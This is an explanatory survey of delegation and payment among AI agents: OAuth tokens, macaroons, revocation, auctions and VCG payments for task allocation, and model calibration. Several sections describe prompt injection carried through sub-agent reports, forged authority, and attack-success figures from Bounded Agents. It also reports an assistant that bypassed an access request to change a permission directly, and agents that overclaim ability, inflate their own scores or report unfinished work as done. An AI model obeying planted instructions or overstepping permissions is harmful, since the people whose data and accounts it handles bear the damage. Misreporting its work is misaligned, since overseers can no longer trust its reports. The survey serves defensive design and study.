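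For delegation, the orchestrator sends an authorization server two tokens, one that identifies Ines and one that identifies C, and asks for read access to the calendar service. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token that names Ines and C and expires in 600 seconds. C shows this token to the calendar service. If C later passes part of the work to D, the next token can name D as the current actor and C as an earlier one.

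The standard makes the second token optional and lets whoever runs the server decide whether the new token names both parties. *Bounded Agents* points out that the standard has no step that calculates a narrower scope at each handover. A careless request can even allow more than Ines intended. According to Jones and colleagues, a token requested for several scopes and several services covers every combination of scope and service. If the scopes are simply "read" and "send" and the services are calendar and mail, the token also lets the agent read her mail. Requesting two separate tokens avoids this.

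*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth to cover the first step of the chain, from the person to the agent. It uses three tokens. The first comes from Ines's ordinary login, and the second describes the agent. Ines signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do, when its authority ends, and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn that authority.

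A description of an agent's capabilities can matter as much as its identity. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal gives it all of a patient's records, including a specialist's video. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the file. If its credentials had stated this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

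In South and colleagues' design, Ines would write the limits in ordinary language, a language model would turn them into precise rules, and she would check the rules before they took effect. South and colleagues prefer limits on resources to limits on tasks, as does *Overlaying Governance*. They report no experiments and leave open how reliably a model would translate such instructions.

Capabilities are older than either. Dennis and Van Horn introduced them in 1966. A capability works somewhat like a key: it refers to a particular resource, and holding it gives access to that resource. Macaroons, a form of token from 2014, let any holder add conditions. The calendar service starts with a secret key k and computes a signature s₀ for a token that opens Ines's calendars. The orchestrator adds the condition c₁, "work calendar, read only", and then c₂, "until 10:10", and computes

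s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) and s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

C receives both conditions and s₂, but not the earlier signatures. When C uses the token, the service repeats the calculation from k and compares the result with s₂. If C deletes the time limit, the signatures no longer match, and C can't work back from s₂ to s₁ because H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. C can still add a third condition for D without asking the service or a central server.

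Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens of this kind for AI agents. In their example, a token gives read-only access to one project folder on Google Drive. The conditions stay attached when the token is passed on, but they don't show who added them unless they name the agents. Anyone who copies the token can use it too, unless a condition restricts it to one holder. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a language model may choose the scope of the first grant, and that the cryptography only stops later agents from widening it.

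### Taking a permission back

Suppose Ines cancels the orchestrator's access after three minutes. With Token Exchange, C's token may keep working for another seven minutes, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues leave it to each system to pass cancellations along. Short lifetimes limit the damage, but C then has to request a new token whenever a task outlasts its token.

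Tomašev and colleagues would match a permission's lifetime to the stakes. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, easily undone work. They would get access for sensitive work only when they needed it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If monitoring flagged suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the tokens along the whole chain at once.

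*Overlaying Governance* makes this easier by keeping the delegations in one central record. When C tries to open the calendar, the system refuses unless it finds a person who may open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to C, and an active session for C in the right part of the organisation. When Ines removes her delegation to the orchestrator, C therefore loses access at its next attempt, unless another valid chain supports it. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, also keeps alternative chains, so if Ines and a colleague share an agent, the colleague can still use it after Ines withdraws her delegation.

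The drawback is that every access requires a check with the central record. *Overlaying Governance* measured how long these checks took on simulated versions of a document store and a workplace chat system, with up to about 786,000 stored relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case. Adding agents roughly doubled the average time in the largest cases, because a few checks were much slower than the rest. The tests measured only speed and did not include attacks.

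The framework also comes with a proof that an agent's access is limited by that of a person at the start of the chain. This is weaker than attenuation, because the proof shows that C can't read anything Ines can't read but doesn't rule out C having more access than the orchestrator. Whoever writes the rules for a particular system has to define which scopes count as narrower.

### Standards work in late 2026

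Developers still lack a common way to describe a chain of agents. A token can list earlier actors, but no shared rules cover how to preserve, extend or validate the list, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes six formats, some of which disclose the whole chain and some only part of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different types of OAuth token. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) observes that logs often record isolated events without showing who delegated what to whom.

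All three are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another draft, has got further. An IETF working group on software identity has adopted it, and by September 2026 the group's own version had replaced it. The draft recommends ways to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues include people from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. According to API Evangelist's summary, they advise that agents should carry delegation through Token Exchange and related standards, and that developers shouldn't use permanent API keys as an agent's identity.

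The same working group is writing a document that defines credentials a piece of software can use to prove what it is. According to minutes of the July 2026 IETF meeting, the document was in its last round of review, and its editors hoped to finish it before the next meeting.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software agents in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo's conference session on the next steps was scheduled for 10 November. According to Biometric Update, one of NIST's proposed principles is to separate the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is allowed.

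The common protocols do little by themselves to narrow permissions. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside tools, gives an agent full use of a tool or none. It has no built-in way to limit the agent to reading. A firm that wants to give C access to one calendar for ten minutes must build that restriction into the calendar service or put its own gateway in front of it.

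### The confused deputy

Suppose C isn't permitted to send email. It can use its report to ask the orchestrator to send one instead. If the orchestrator agrees, C gets the email sent without either agent exceeding its own permissions. Hardy described this problem in 1988 as the confused deputy, in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged one to act for it.

A deputy can overstep its role even when no one is attacking it. An article in Biometric Update describes its author's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. The article recommends that the application recognise the assistant as the caller and refuse the change. A separate service, whose credentials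 the assistant never sees, would make the change after the right person approved it.

Another remedy is to check a request against the permissions of the agent that made it. If the orchestrator forwards C's request together with C's token, the mail service will reject the request. In a capability system, C would have to attach a capability for sending mail, which it doesn't have.

This works when a request arrives as a separate item. But an orchestrator that runs on a language model reads Ines's instructions, C's report and the customer's messages as one body of text. It may be impossible to tell which sentence led it to send an email. The orchestrator must also act on C's reports to do its job. When C reports that Thursday at two is free, the orchestrator should email the customer, even though C couldn't. A ban on doing anything for C that C couldn't do itself would defeat the purpose of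 delegation.

### Instructions that travel in reports

Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. Someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. C might read a meeting invitation that contains such text and repeat it in its report. C can do little with the instruction, but the orchestrator can send mail and might obey it. Attenuation gives agents lower in a chain fewer permissions, but their reports go to agents with more. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that planted text can make each agent copy it to the next.

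*Overlaying Governance* gives an example with a planning agent, a document reader and a coding agent. A document contains an instruction to publish the firm's code. The system refuses to let the document reader, which has permission only to read documents, carry it out. But the planner can give the coding agent access to the code. If the document reader's report persuades the planner to do this, every link in the chain of permissions back to the person is valid, so the system will let the coding agent publish the code.

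*Bounded Agents* cites two measurements of how often planted instructions succeed. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, all 13 leading models sometimes complied, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. On the TRAP benchmark, the rates ranged from 13% to 43% across six models. Even at 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who can make about 140 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

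These figures don't show whether a model obeys another agent more readily than it obeys a user. Researchers would have to send a model the same request with the same permissions, once from an agent and once from a user, and neither benchmark includes this test. Sub-agents tend to follow instructions, which suggests that they would often comply with an orchestrator, but the size of any difference is unknown.

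### Forged authority

An agent may also claim to speak for someone else. C might receive a message that Ines has approved access to her private calendar, or that the orchestrator has handed the job to a new manager. Claudius, the shop agent in Anthropic's office, announced the wrong chief executive after receiving a few chat messages with unsupported claims.

South and colleagues want agents to verify each other's identity and authority before they cooperate. Their example is a hospital's agent that submits a claim to an insurer's agent. Without verification, an outsider could pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer's agent could reject genuine ones out of caution. A secure connection protects the messages but doesn't prove that the sender represents the hospital.

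An agent also shouldn't obey a request just because the sender has proved its identity. SAGA, another system in the survey, separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. An agent could then accept messages from the orchestrator and still check whether each request falls within what Ines delegated.

For actions with serious effects, *Bounded Agents* requires a single-use approval for one exact action, including its target and details. If Ines approves an email to one customer, the orchestrator can't use her approval to send a different email. Biometric Update adds that the proof of approval should be something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check. If the agent can press the approval button itself, the record doesn't show that a person approved the action.

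A signature shows who sent an instruction, but not why. An orchestrator that is following a planted instruction will still sign its orders correctly, so C will find nothing wrong with them. Ines can also approve a bad request if she doesn't read it closely. Requiring several people to approve would make this mistake less likely but take longer.

### Harm within the permissions granted

Attenuation can't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. *Bounded Agents* tested this risk on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 simulated attacks, made up of 510 direct-harm attacks and 544 data-theft attacks. Under the paper's full set of rules, 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

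The rules blocked all the attempts to steal data. Narrowing permissions wouldn't have been enough, because an agent allowed to read a document and send mail can leak the document by doing both. The framework therefore keeps a history of the session and bans certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside the firm. The history covers the whole chain, so splitting the two steps between sub-agents doesn't help. But someone has to list the dangerous combinations in advance. When the researcher removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts to steal data succeeded.

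These bans would block Ines's request, because the orchestrator has to read her calendar and then write to a customer, which is the same pattern as a leak. The framework lets the person who starts a session lift a ban on two actions that the task needs. But once the ban is lifted, it can't stop the orchestrator from sending Ines's other appointments to the customer.

A second set of tests used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. The researcher inserted the attacker's chosen action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so that the results didn't depend on how easily the model was fooled. The framework cut the success rate of leaks from between 75% and 100% to zero. The rate for destructive actions, such as deleting files, fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the rate for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5%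 to 12.1%. Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded. In 12 of them, the agent created a false calendar event during a task that legitimately involved writing data, and the rules didn't distinguish between kinds of writing.

The protection also blocked some legitimate tasks. The share of tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve flagged actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. All the tests were simulations, and the researcher designed the attacks that targeted the framework itself. One of those attacks succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the history resets with each session.

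Finer permissions would reduce the remaining risk. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting an agent to specific operations or rows of a table. The calendar service could give C only the free hours, without names or places, so C would have no private details to leak. C could still wrongly report that Thursday at two is free when Ines has another meeting then.

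## Payment: how agents bid for tasks

An orchestrator can limit what C may read, but it often has to rely on C's estimate of how long a task will take. If C belongs to another firm, the orchestrator also can't order it to do the work, so it has to offer something in return. Money is more flexible than a favour because C can spend it on help from anyone. But C has an incentive to overstate its costs. An auction weakens that incentive by making C compete with A and B.

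### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out a way for computers to distribute tasks by negotiation, and demonstrates it on a network of sensors. The agent handing out a task is the manager, and the agents that might do it are contractors. These roles last for one task, so a contractor that passes on part of its task becomes the manager of that part.

Suppose the firm's accounts agent needs another agent to do T3, going through staff expenses. It announces the task with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Each contractor compares the announcement with its own abilities and either bids or declines. A bids 5 hours, B bids 7 and C bids 4. The accounts agent awards the task to C, sends it the full instructions and turns the others down. C reports the result when it finishes, or sends a cancellation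 if it can't.

Announcing every task to every agent creates a lot of traffic, so Smith suggested keeping messages short and contacting only agents that might suit the task. A manager that already knows the right contractor can make it an offer directly. A busy contractor can still bid by stating when it will be free. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a 2025 standard for communication between agents from different vendors, makes it easier to find suitable bidders. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes how each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills, its address and how to log in.

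Agents that share a goal can bid with honest estimates. If they don't share one, the same messages amount to a sealed-bid auction, and the original protocol leaves two gaps. One is that a contractor can cancel without penalty, so a selfish one could bid for everything and do only the most profitable tasks. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser added a charge for withdrawing, which both sides agree on in advance. If C has promised to do T3 and then finds a job that pays 3 more, a charge of 2 won't stop it from leaving, but the manager gets some compensation.

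The protocol also doesn't specify how much to bid. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, gives a simple answer, which is to bid the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of a task given the tasks an agent already has. If agent q has the tasks T_q and considers taking on T, its marginal cost is

c_q(T_q + T) − c_q(T_q)

An agent r that wants to give up T saves

c_r(T_r) − c_r(T_r − T)

If r saves more than q's extra cost, both gain from a trade at any price in between.

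### When trading one task at a time gets stuck

Sandholm used bids of this kind in 1993 for delivery companies whose dispatch centres passed jobs to one another. Marginal cost matters in delivery because a lorry already going to a town can carry another parcel at little extra cost. In the running example, an agent's total cost is the sum of its costs for each task. If the agents may hold any number of tasks, they can always reach the cheapest allocation, which has a total cost of 9, by trading one task at a time.

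Agents that trade tasks one at a time can miss a worthwhile trade when the tasks require the same preparation. Suppose C has two tasks that both require it to learn how a supplier's accounts work. Learning takes C 4 hours and each task takes another hour, for a total of 6. A would need 3 hours to learn the accounts and an hour for each task, for a total of 5, so A should do both. But if C gives up only one task, it still has to learn the accounts for the other, so it saves 1 hour while A takes on 4. No price suits both agents. If C offers the two tasks together, it saves 6 hours and A takes on 5, so any price worth between 5 and 6 hours of work suits both.

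A limit on how many tasks an agent can hold can also leave agents in a position where no swap between two of them lowers the total. Suppose each agent can hold only one task, and A starts with T3, B with T1 and C with T2, for a total of 14. Every swap between two agents leaves the total at 14. Only a three-way exchange that gives T1 to A, T2 to B and T3 to C lowers it to 9.

Sandholm later distinguished four kinds of deal: passing on one task, passing on a bundle, swapping tasks between two agents, and exchanging tasks among three or more. He proved that each kind can improve some allocations that the other three cannot. If agents can combine all four in a single deal, a finite series of deals that benefit everyone involved will reach the best allocation. But agents have to find these deals, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

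If the manager auctions tasks one at a time, an agent that can do two tasks together at a lower cost has to bid on the first while guessing whether it will win the second. The manager can instead let agents bid on bundles of tasks, but the number of possible bundles roughly doubles with each added task, from 7 for three tasks to 1,023 for ten.

### The second-price rule

Suppose the manager holds a separate auction for each task and pays each winner what it asked for. B can do T2 at a cost of 3, but it will ask for as much as it thinks it can get. If B wrongly expects the next-lowest bid to be 6, it might ask for 5.5. C, whose cost is 5, could then win by asking for 5.2, even though B could do the task for less.

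In 1961, the economist William Vickrey proposed a rule that removes the need to guess what others will bid. The lowest bidder for a task wins it but is paid the second-lowest bid. If A, B and C bid their true costs, the results are as follows.

| Task | Winner | Winner's cost | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| T2 | B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| T3 | C | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 14 | 5 |

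The manager pays 14 for work that costs 9. The agents keep the other 5 as profit, and in return the manager gets the cheapest allocation without knowing their costs beforehand.

B can't gain by misstating its cost of 3 for T2. Its bid determines only whether it wins, while C's bid of 5 sets the payment, so B receives 5 whether it bids 1, 3 or 4.9. If it bids more than 5, it loses the task and its profit of 2. Bidding below its cost would help B win only if C bid less than 3. If C bid 2, for instance, B could win by bidding 1, but it would receive 2 for work that costs it 3.

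The rule also makes two lies from the earlier example unprofitable. If A says T1 costs it 5, the task goes to B, and A misses out on a profit of 2. If C claims every task costs it 1, it wins all three and receives 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 for work that costs it 15.

These results assume that C cares only about the payment. Suppose that T2 comes with access to suppliers' bills, and C can sell what it learns from them for 4. Its net cost for T2 falls from 5 to 1, so it bids 1, beats B and receives 3. C's bid accurately reflects how much it wants the task, but the manager can't tell from the bid why C wants it. So before opening the bids, the manager has to decide who may see the bills, for instance by setting conditions in the announcement. The rule also stops working if bidders agree on their bids in advance.

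### The general payment formula

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to any set of tasks, including tasks that cost less together. The manager asks for every agent's costs and chooses the allocation with the lowest total. Let C(all) stand for that total, C(−i) for the lowest total if agent i were absent, and c_i for what agent i says its own share costs. Agent i then receives

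p_i = C(−i) − (C(all) − c_i)

The payment equals the amount that agent i's presence saves the others. Without B, the cheapest allocation would give T1 to A and the other two tasks to C, for a total cost of 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. With B, the total cost is 9, of which B's share is 3, so A and C spend 9 − 3 = 6. B receives 11 − 6 = 5, the same as in the separate auction.

Agents have an incentive to report their true costs. Agent i's profit is its payment minus its true cost, which equals C(−i) minus the total of everyone else's reported costs and its own true cost. Agent i can't influence C(−i), so it does best when that total is as low as possible. If it reports its true costs, the manager will pick the allocation with the lowest total. An agent can still sometimes gain by splitting its bid for several tasks between false names, though not in a second-price auction for a single task.

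The formula works only if every agent has a possible replacement. If every agent could take only one task, the others could not complete all three without B, and the formula would give no finite payment. The price can also exceed what the job is worth. Suppose closing the books is worth 12 to the firm. The work costs 9, so it should go ahead, but the manager would have to pay 14. Bhatt and colleagues cite a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite showing that this problem is hard to avoid. In general, no rule for trade between a buyer and a seller can make every worthwhile trade happen, keep both sides honest, leave neither worse off and avoid a subsidy.

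### Honest bids can delay the finish

VCG minimizes the total cost, which can leave one agent with all the work. Suppose A needs 3 hours for each of three tasks, and B and C need 3.1 hours for each. Giving all three tasks to A takes 9 hours of work, while giving each agent one task takes 9.2, so VCG gives them all to A. The job finishes after 9 hours, although the agents could have finished in 3.1 by working in parallel.

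With n agents, VCG can take up to n times as long as the fastest schedule. In the fastest schedule, each agent works for at most the schedule's length, so the total work is at most n times that length. VCG minimizes total work, so its total is no higher, and even a single agent doing all of it would finish within n times the fastest schedule's length.

Nisan and Ronen introduced this problem in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (1999). They conjectured that no truthful rule without random choices can guarantee a schedule that takes less than n times as long as the fastest one, but they could prove only that no such rule guarantees less than twice the fastest time. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full conjecture in 2023. More computing power doesn't help, because the limit comes from the agents' incentive to misreport.

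The difficulty arises because truthfulness restricts the rule. If A lowers its reported times for the tasks it has won and raises them for the tasks it has lost, a truthful rule must give A exactly the same tasks. But a manager trying to finish early would often want to change them, since A would be faster at its own tasks and have time to take on another one.

The theorem concerns the worst case. In the running example, VCG gives each agent one task and the job finishes in 4 hours, the shortest possible time. A manager could also set a limit of one task per agent and use VCG within it, provided there are spare agents to replace any that drop out. This prevents one agent from getting too many tasks but does badly when one agent is much faster than the rest. If A needs 1 hour for each task and everyone else needs 100, A should do all three.

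Nisan and Ronen found another way to get both honest reports and the fastest schedule. It requires the manager to measure how long each task actually took and to pay only afterwards. The payment covers each agent's costs and adds a bonus that depends on when the whole job finished.

### Paying agents that may fail

Agents can also hide how likely they are to fail. *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design* (Porter, Ronen, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2008) studies this problem in a model where each agent privately knows its cost and its chance of success.

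Suppose T3 is worth 20 to the manager if someone completes it and nothing otherwise. A can do it at a cost of 5 and succeeds 90% of the time, so hiring A is worth 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 on average. C can do it at a cost of 4 but succeeds only half the time, so hiring C is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6. The task should go to A.

If C claims that it always succeeds, hiring it appears to be worth 16, and it wins. Under a VCG payment based on the claims alone, C receives 20 − 13 = 7 whether or not it succeeds, for a profit of 3. Paying only for completed work reduces the incentive to lie. With an even chance of success, C would receive 3.5 on average, which is less than its cost of 4. But if its cost were 3, it would still gain 0.5 on average by lying.

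To make honesty the best choice in every case, the payment has to depend on the outcome. The winner receives the value it delivers, minus what the manager could have gained from the next-best agent. If C won with its false claim, it would receive 7 for success but pay 13 for failure. On average, it would lose 3 in payments and spend another 4 on the work. If both agents report honestly, A wins, receiving 14 for success and paying 6 for failure. Its average profit is 7 after its own costs.

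An agent therefore needs enough money to cover a failure, perhaps as a deposit, which could shut out new agents even if they are reliable. Porter and colleagues found workable rules for several settings and proved that none exist for some others. The manager must also be able to tell success from failure. Otherwise, payment on completion gives agents another reason to report unfinished work as done.

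### Auctions that choose a model

Several recent systems use auctions to choose between language models, even though the models gain nothing by winning. The aim is to use a cheap model when it is good enough and an expensive one when it isn't. Programs that make this choice are called routers, and most base it on the task description alone.

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) started by measuring how much a model's size affects its success. They gave 753 search and programming tasks to four sizes of the language model Qwen3, priced from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens. Each task took human experts between a few seconds and an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model achieved about 90% of the largest model's success rate. On the hardest, it achieved only 25% in search and 17% in programming.

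In a system called SALE, each of four models submits a short plan as its bid. The estimated cost is the model's price multiplied by the length of the plan, because long plans tend to lead to long runs and more failures. The estimated value combines a measure of how much information the plan contains with scores from 0 to 5 from all four models, including the one that wrote it. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Any cheaper model can then look at winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and submit a better plan.

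SALE solved 67.3% of the search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and 61.1% of the programming tasks, compared with 58.4%. The average price per million tokens fell by 42% on search and 25% on programming. None of the four existing routers in the comparison matched SALE's success rate. One of them, Willingness-to-Pay, cost $0.11 per million tokens on programming, compared with $0.27 for SALE, but solved only 50.1% of the tasks. FrugalGPT, which tries models one after another until an answer looks reliable, cost more than always using the largest model because it often ran several models on the same task. SALE's auction used less than 1% of the total computation.

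The largest model helped to score the plans, so it contributed even when a smaller model got the task. An agent with a stake in the outcome could easily manipulate the scores by giving itself a 5 and its rivals a 0. It could also write a short plan to look cheap and then do something else. SALE has no payments to discourage this, but it doesn't need them as long as one operator runs all the models.

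Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, ask for less information. Their system splits a question into a few steps and asks each model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do a step correctly. It then corrects the answer for overconfidence and calculates a bid:

bid = p^γ − β × cost

Here p is the corrected confidence, γ is a number up to 1 that makes small differences between high values matter less, and β sets how much cost counts. Suppose γ is 1, one model has confidence 0.9 and cost 0.8, and another has confidence 0.8 and cost 0.1. The expensive model wins by about 0.90 to 0.80 when β is 0.001, but the cheap one wins by 0.75 to 0.50 when β is 0.5.

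Correcting the models' confidence matters more than the auction itself. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the best single model scored 53.3%, while the auction scored 49.3% with raw confidence and 55.3% with corrected confidence. An auction picks the most confident bidder, so without the correction it tends to pick models that overestimate themselves. These models gain nothing by exaggerating, so some inaccurate bids would remain even if payments removed every reason to lie.

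With the correction, Agora beat the best single model on all five benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 8.7 percentage points. Some of the gains are uncertain. The improvement on a mathematics competition, from 89.5% to 93.3%, is about one problem out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the top score of 71.9% depended on Agora learning from the correct answers as it went along. Without them it scored 70.7%, still above the 69.3% of the best competing router. On scientific programming, Agora did slightly worse than a method that starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one when the cheap model's answers disagree.

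Agora also adds overhead by querying every eligible model for its confidence at every step. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 on MathVision increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5% to 78.5%, while accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.1%.

### Bidders with interests of their own

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, come closer to a real market. Their system matches many clients, each with a request, to agents run by different providers. A trusted hub predicts how well, how fast and at what cost each agent would serve each client. It then finds the matching with the highest total value minus cost, without giving any agent more requests than it can handle. Clients pay a VCG price:

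p_j = W(all without j) − (W(all) − w_j) + c_j

W is the highest total value minus cost, w_j is what client j's own match adds to it, and c_j is the cost of serving client j. Suppose two clients want the only free agent, serving either costs 3, and the request is worth 10 to the first client and 8 to the second. The first client wins, so W and w_j are both 10 − 3 = 7. Without that client, the total would be 8 − 3 = 5, so it pays 5 − (7 − 7) + 3 = 8. Without a rival, it would pay only the cost of 3.

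Clients therefore have no reason to misstate what a request is worth to them. The proof doesn't cover the agents that do the work. Liu and colleagues assume that these agents report their costs honestly, because the hub can calculate the costs from the number of tokens and the price per token. But that calculation gives what a provider charges, which could be quite different from the provider's own costs. In a simulation of 100 rounds, honest bidders earned more than bidders who consistently bid high, low or at random, but these are only a few of the possible ways to cheat.

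Much of the saving comes from memory. An agent that has already processed the start of a conversation can reuse that work, so it is often cheaper to send the next question to the same agent. IEMAS reused 80% of this work on one set of conversations, compared with 53% for the best competing router. Liu and colleagues report that IEMAS cost about 35% less on that set than a router called MFRouter, but the saving was 27% compared with RouterDC, the cheapest rival. IEMAS was 16% cheaper than its nearest rival on a set of harder reasoning questions, and 3% more expensive on a set with long contexts.

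In COALESCE, the system that Bhatt and colleagues propose, a client agent decides without an auction whether to outsource a task. It estimates what doing the task itself would cost and compares this with each contractor's price plus the costs of communication, checking, delay and possible failure. It then picks the contractor with the best overall score or keeps the task. Contractors can set prices in their own interest, and no payment rule gives them a reason to reveal their true costs.

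The simulated saving was 41.8%. In a test with 240 tasks and contractors based on GPT-4 and Claude, Bhatt and colleagues report a saving of 20.3% when the client occasionally tried a contractor at random. Without these random trials, the reported saving was 1.9%, but that run had only 35 tasks. These savings are hard to reconcile with the prices. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while the contractors charged between $0.80 and $2.00, so every outsourced task should have cost far more than a local one. The client outsourced only 11.4% of the tasks, and the log lists 28 calls to outside models. The experiment isn't good evidence that agents save money by hiring one another.

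| System | What decides who gets a task | Who pays | Whose honesty the payments reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALE | Score for a plan | Nobody | Nobody's |
| Agora | Corrected confidence minus cost | Nobody | Nobody's |
| IEMAS | Predicted value minus cost | Clients | Clients' |
| COALESCE | Client's estimate of price and risk | Clients | Nobody's |

SALE and Agora therefore show that a bidding formula can route work well among cooperative models, but not what would happen if the models belonged to competing firms. IEMAS allows for self-interested buyers, but none of the four systems has a payment rule that makes self-interested workers reveal their costs.

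### Buying access and spending money

Agents can also bid for the resources they need for their work. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions for computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of a queue. Each user would start with the same amount of a special currency, so that a rich user's agent couldn't outbid everyone else. The agents would bid according to how much their users wanted each item, and a high bid might need the user's approval.

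The proposal uses a test of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, under which nobody should prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose three users have 10 credits each, and a place at the front of the queue is worth 8 credits to A's user, 5 to B's and 3 to C's. Under the second-price rule, A gets the place for 5 credits and has 5 left. The place and the leftover credits are together worth 10 credits to B's user and 8 to C's, so neither prefers them to the 10 credits they still have. They are worth 13 to A's user, who therefore doesn't prefer what the others have, and the result passes the test.

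But Tomašev and colleagues note that even when agents have equal budgets, a more capable agent may get more for its money. People without an agent wouldn't take part at all.

Some access shouldn't simply be sold to the highest bidder. An agent that misuses a place in a queue can do little harm, but one that misuses access to the firm's ledger could do a lot. The owner therefore has to decide first which agents may have access to the ledger, and those agents can then bid for the work.

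An agent also needs permission to spend money. In 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which records this permission in a "mandate", a digitally signed statement of what a person has authorised. Ines can approve the exact purchase if she is present or, if she won't be, sign a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The orchestrator might then buy a receipt-scanning service for up to 5 before Friday without asking her again. The seller can check the mandate before accepting the order, and the signed records help settle any later dispute about what she allowed.

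x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced the same year, deals with the payment itself. An agent requests a file or service, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller. This suits small purchases from strangers, but anyone who pays gets access, so the seller needs a separate check for anything confidential.

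A spending limit has to cover the whole chain of agents, or each sub-agent could spend the full amount. The limits on irreversible actions in *Bounded Agents* also cover the whole chain. Showing the spending limit to sellers can raise the price, because a seller that sees a maximum of 5 has little reason to offer the service for 3 unless it has to compete with other sellers.

More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, backed Google's protocol when it appeared, but that doesn't show how often agents use it to pay. When agents hire one another, someone also has to check the work before payment, a step most purchases don't need. Agent2Agent tracks whether a task is finished but leaves payment to other systems. In COALESCE, the client pays only after checking the result, so the contractor has to trust the client not to reject good work.

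## Deception and collusion in task markets

Contractors can also cheat a client by exaggerating their abilities, agreeing with rivals to bid high, or persuading the client's agent to accept a bad offer. Each method moves money in a different way, so a defence against one may not work against another.

### Overclaiming

In the earlier example, T3 is worth 20 to the firm. C succeeds only half the time, but it wins T3 from the more reliable A by claiming that it always succeeds. With a fixed fee of 7, C earns 3. A loses the 7 it would have earned on average if both had been honest. The firm's share falls from 6 to 3 because it pays 7 for work worth 10 on average. C gains 3 by lying, while A and the firm together lose 10.

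A language model that overestimates its chance of success can do the same damage as one that lies, because it submits the same bid. Payment rules that reward honesty therefore work only if agents' estimates are well calibrated, meaning that an agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) found more mixed results. On 93 fairly easy software repairs, Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident, but the other five models were underconfident, some only slightly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder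 repairs, and all three models it tested were badly overconfident. The table compares the success rates the models predicted before starting with the rates they achieved.

| Model | Easier repairs: predicted | Easier repairs: actual | Harder repairs: predicted | Harder repairs: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder repairs) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

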